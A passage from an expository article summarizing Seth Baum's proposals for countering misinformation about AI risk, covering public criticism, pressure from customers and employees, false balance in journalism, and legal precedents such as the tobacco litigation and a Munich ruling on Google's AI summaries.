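Baum also saw drawbacks to criticism. It can end a useful relationship, for example with a developer who might otherwise have listened to safety advice. It can also make the critic look hostile to free speech, and a professional contrarian may enjoy the attention. The slogan about Pinker shows another problem, since only one of the statements Baum called false in Pinker's sentence was clearly false. Penalizing people for refusing to correct a proven error would be fairer, and it wouldn't discourage them from admitting mistakes, as the colonel in the drone story did.

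#### Pressure on companies

AI companies want the public to think their products are safe. Baum argued that companies would have a reason to provide accurate information if customers, investors and employees rewarded it. He compared this to "greenwashing," in which a polluter exaggerates its concern for the environment. A greenwashing advertisement misleads people about the company, but they may still learn from it that humans are warming the planet. Baum acknowledged that the AI equivalent could help bad companies escape responsibility.

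He considered employees especially promising. In 2018, protests by Google's staff led the company to end its work on Project Maven, a military AI program. The dispute showed that employees could change a profitable policy, although it wasn't about misinformation. Employees can also contradict false statements about their own company, unless they have signed an agreement not to criticize it.

#### Real open questions in the media

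Journalists who give equal space to both sides can make a settled question look open, as many did with tobacco and climate change. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports an experiment in which falsely balanced articles lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change, though the result was barely statistically significant. Baum wanted journalists to choose questions that are really open, such as which values an advanced AI should have. For example, they could present two sides on how to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not on whether the attack happened. False balance is a smaller danger in coverage of extinction risk from AI, where leaving out one side would mislead people more than presenting both.

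#### Legal duties

The precedent for legal action is *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the tobacco companies lost. The case began in 1999, after decades of deception. It led to a ruling in 2006, which survived an appeal in 2009. Baum doubted that legal action would work for superintelligence, because AI changes too quickly for such a slow process and courts cannot establish facts about a future technology as rigorously as they did about tobacco. Baum added that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might make existing legal systems irrelevant.

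These objections are strongest for forecasts. A court can more easily decide whether a company lied about a past attack or a test result, because it can demand the records. Courts have also begun to consider what AI systems produce. According to Kasianenko and colleagues, a court in Munich recently held Google liable for false claims in its AI summaries, although Google argued that it warns users about possible errors and that they can check the answers themselves.
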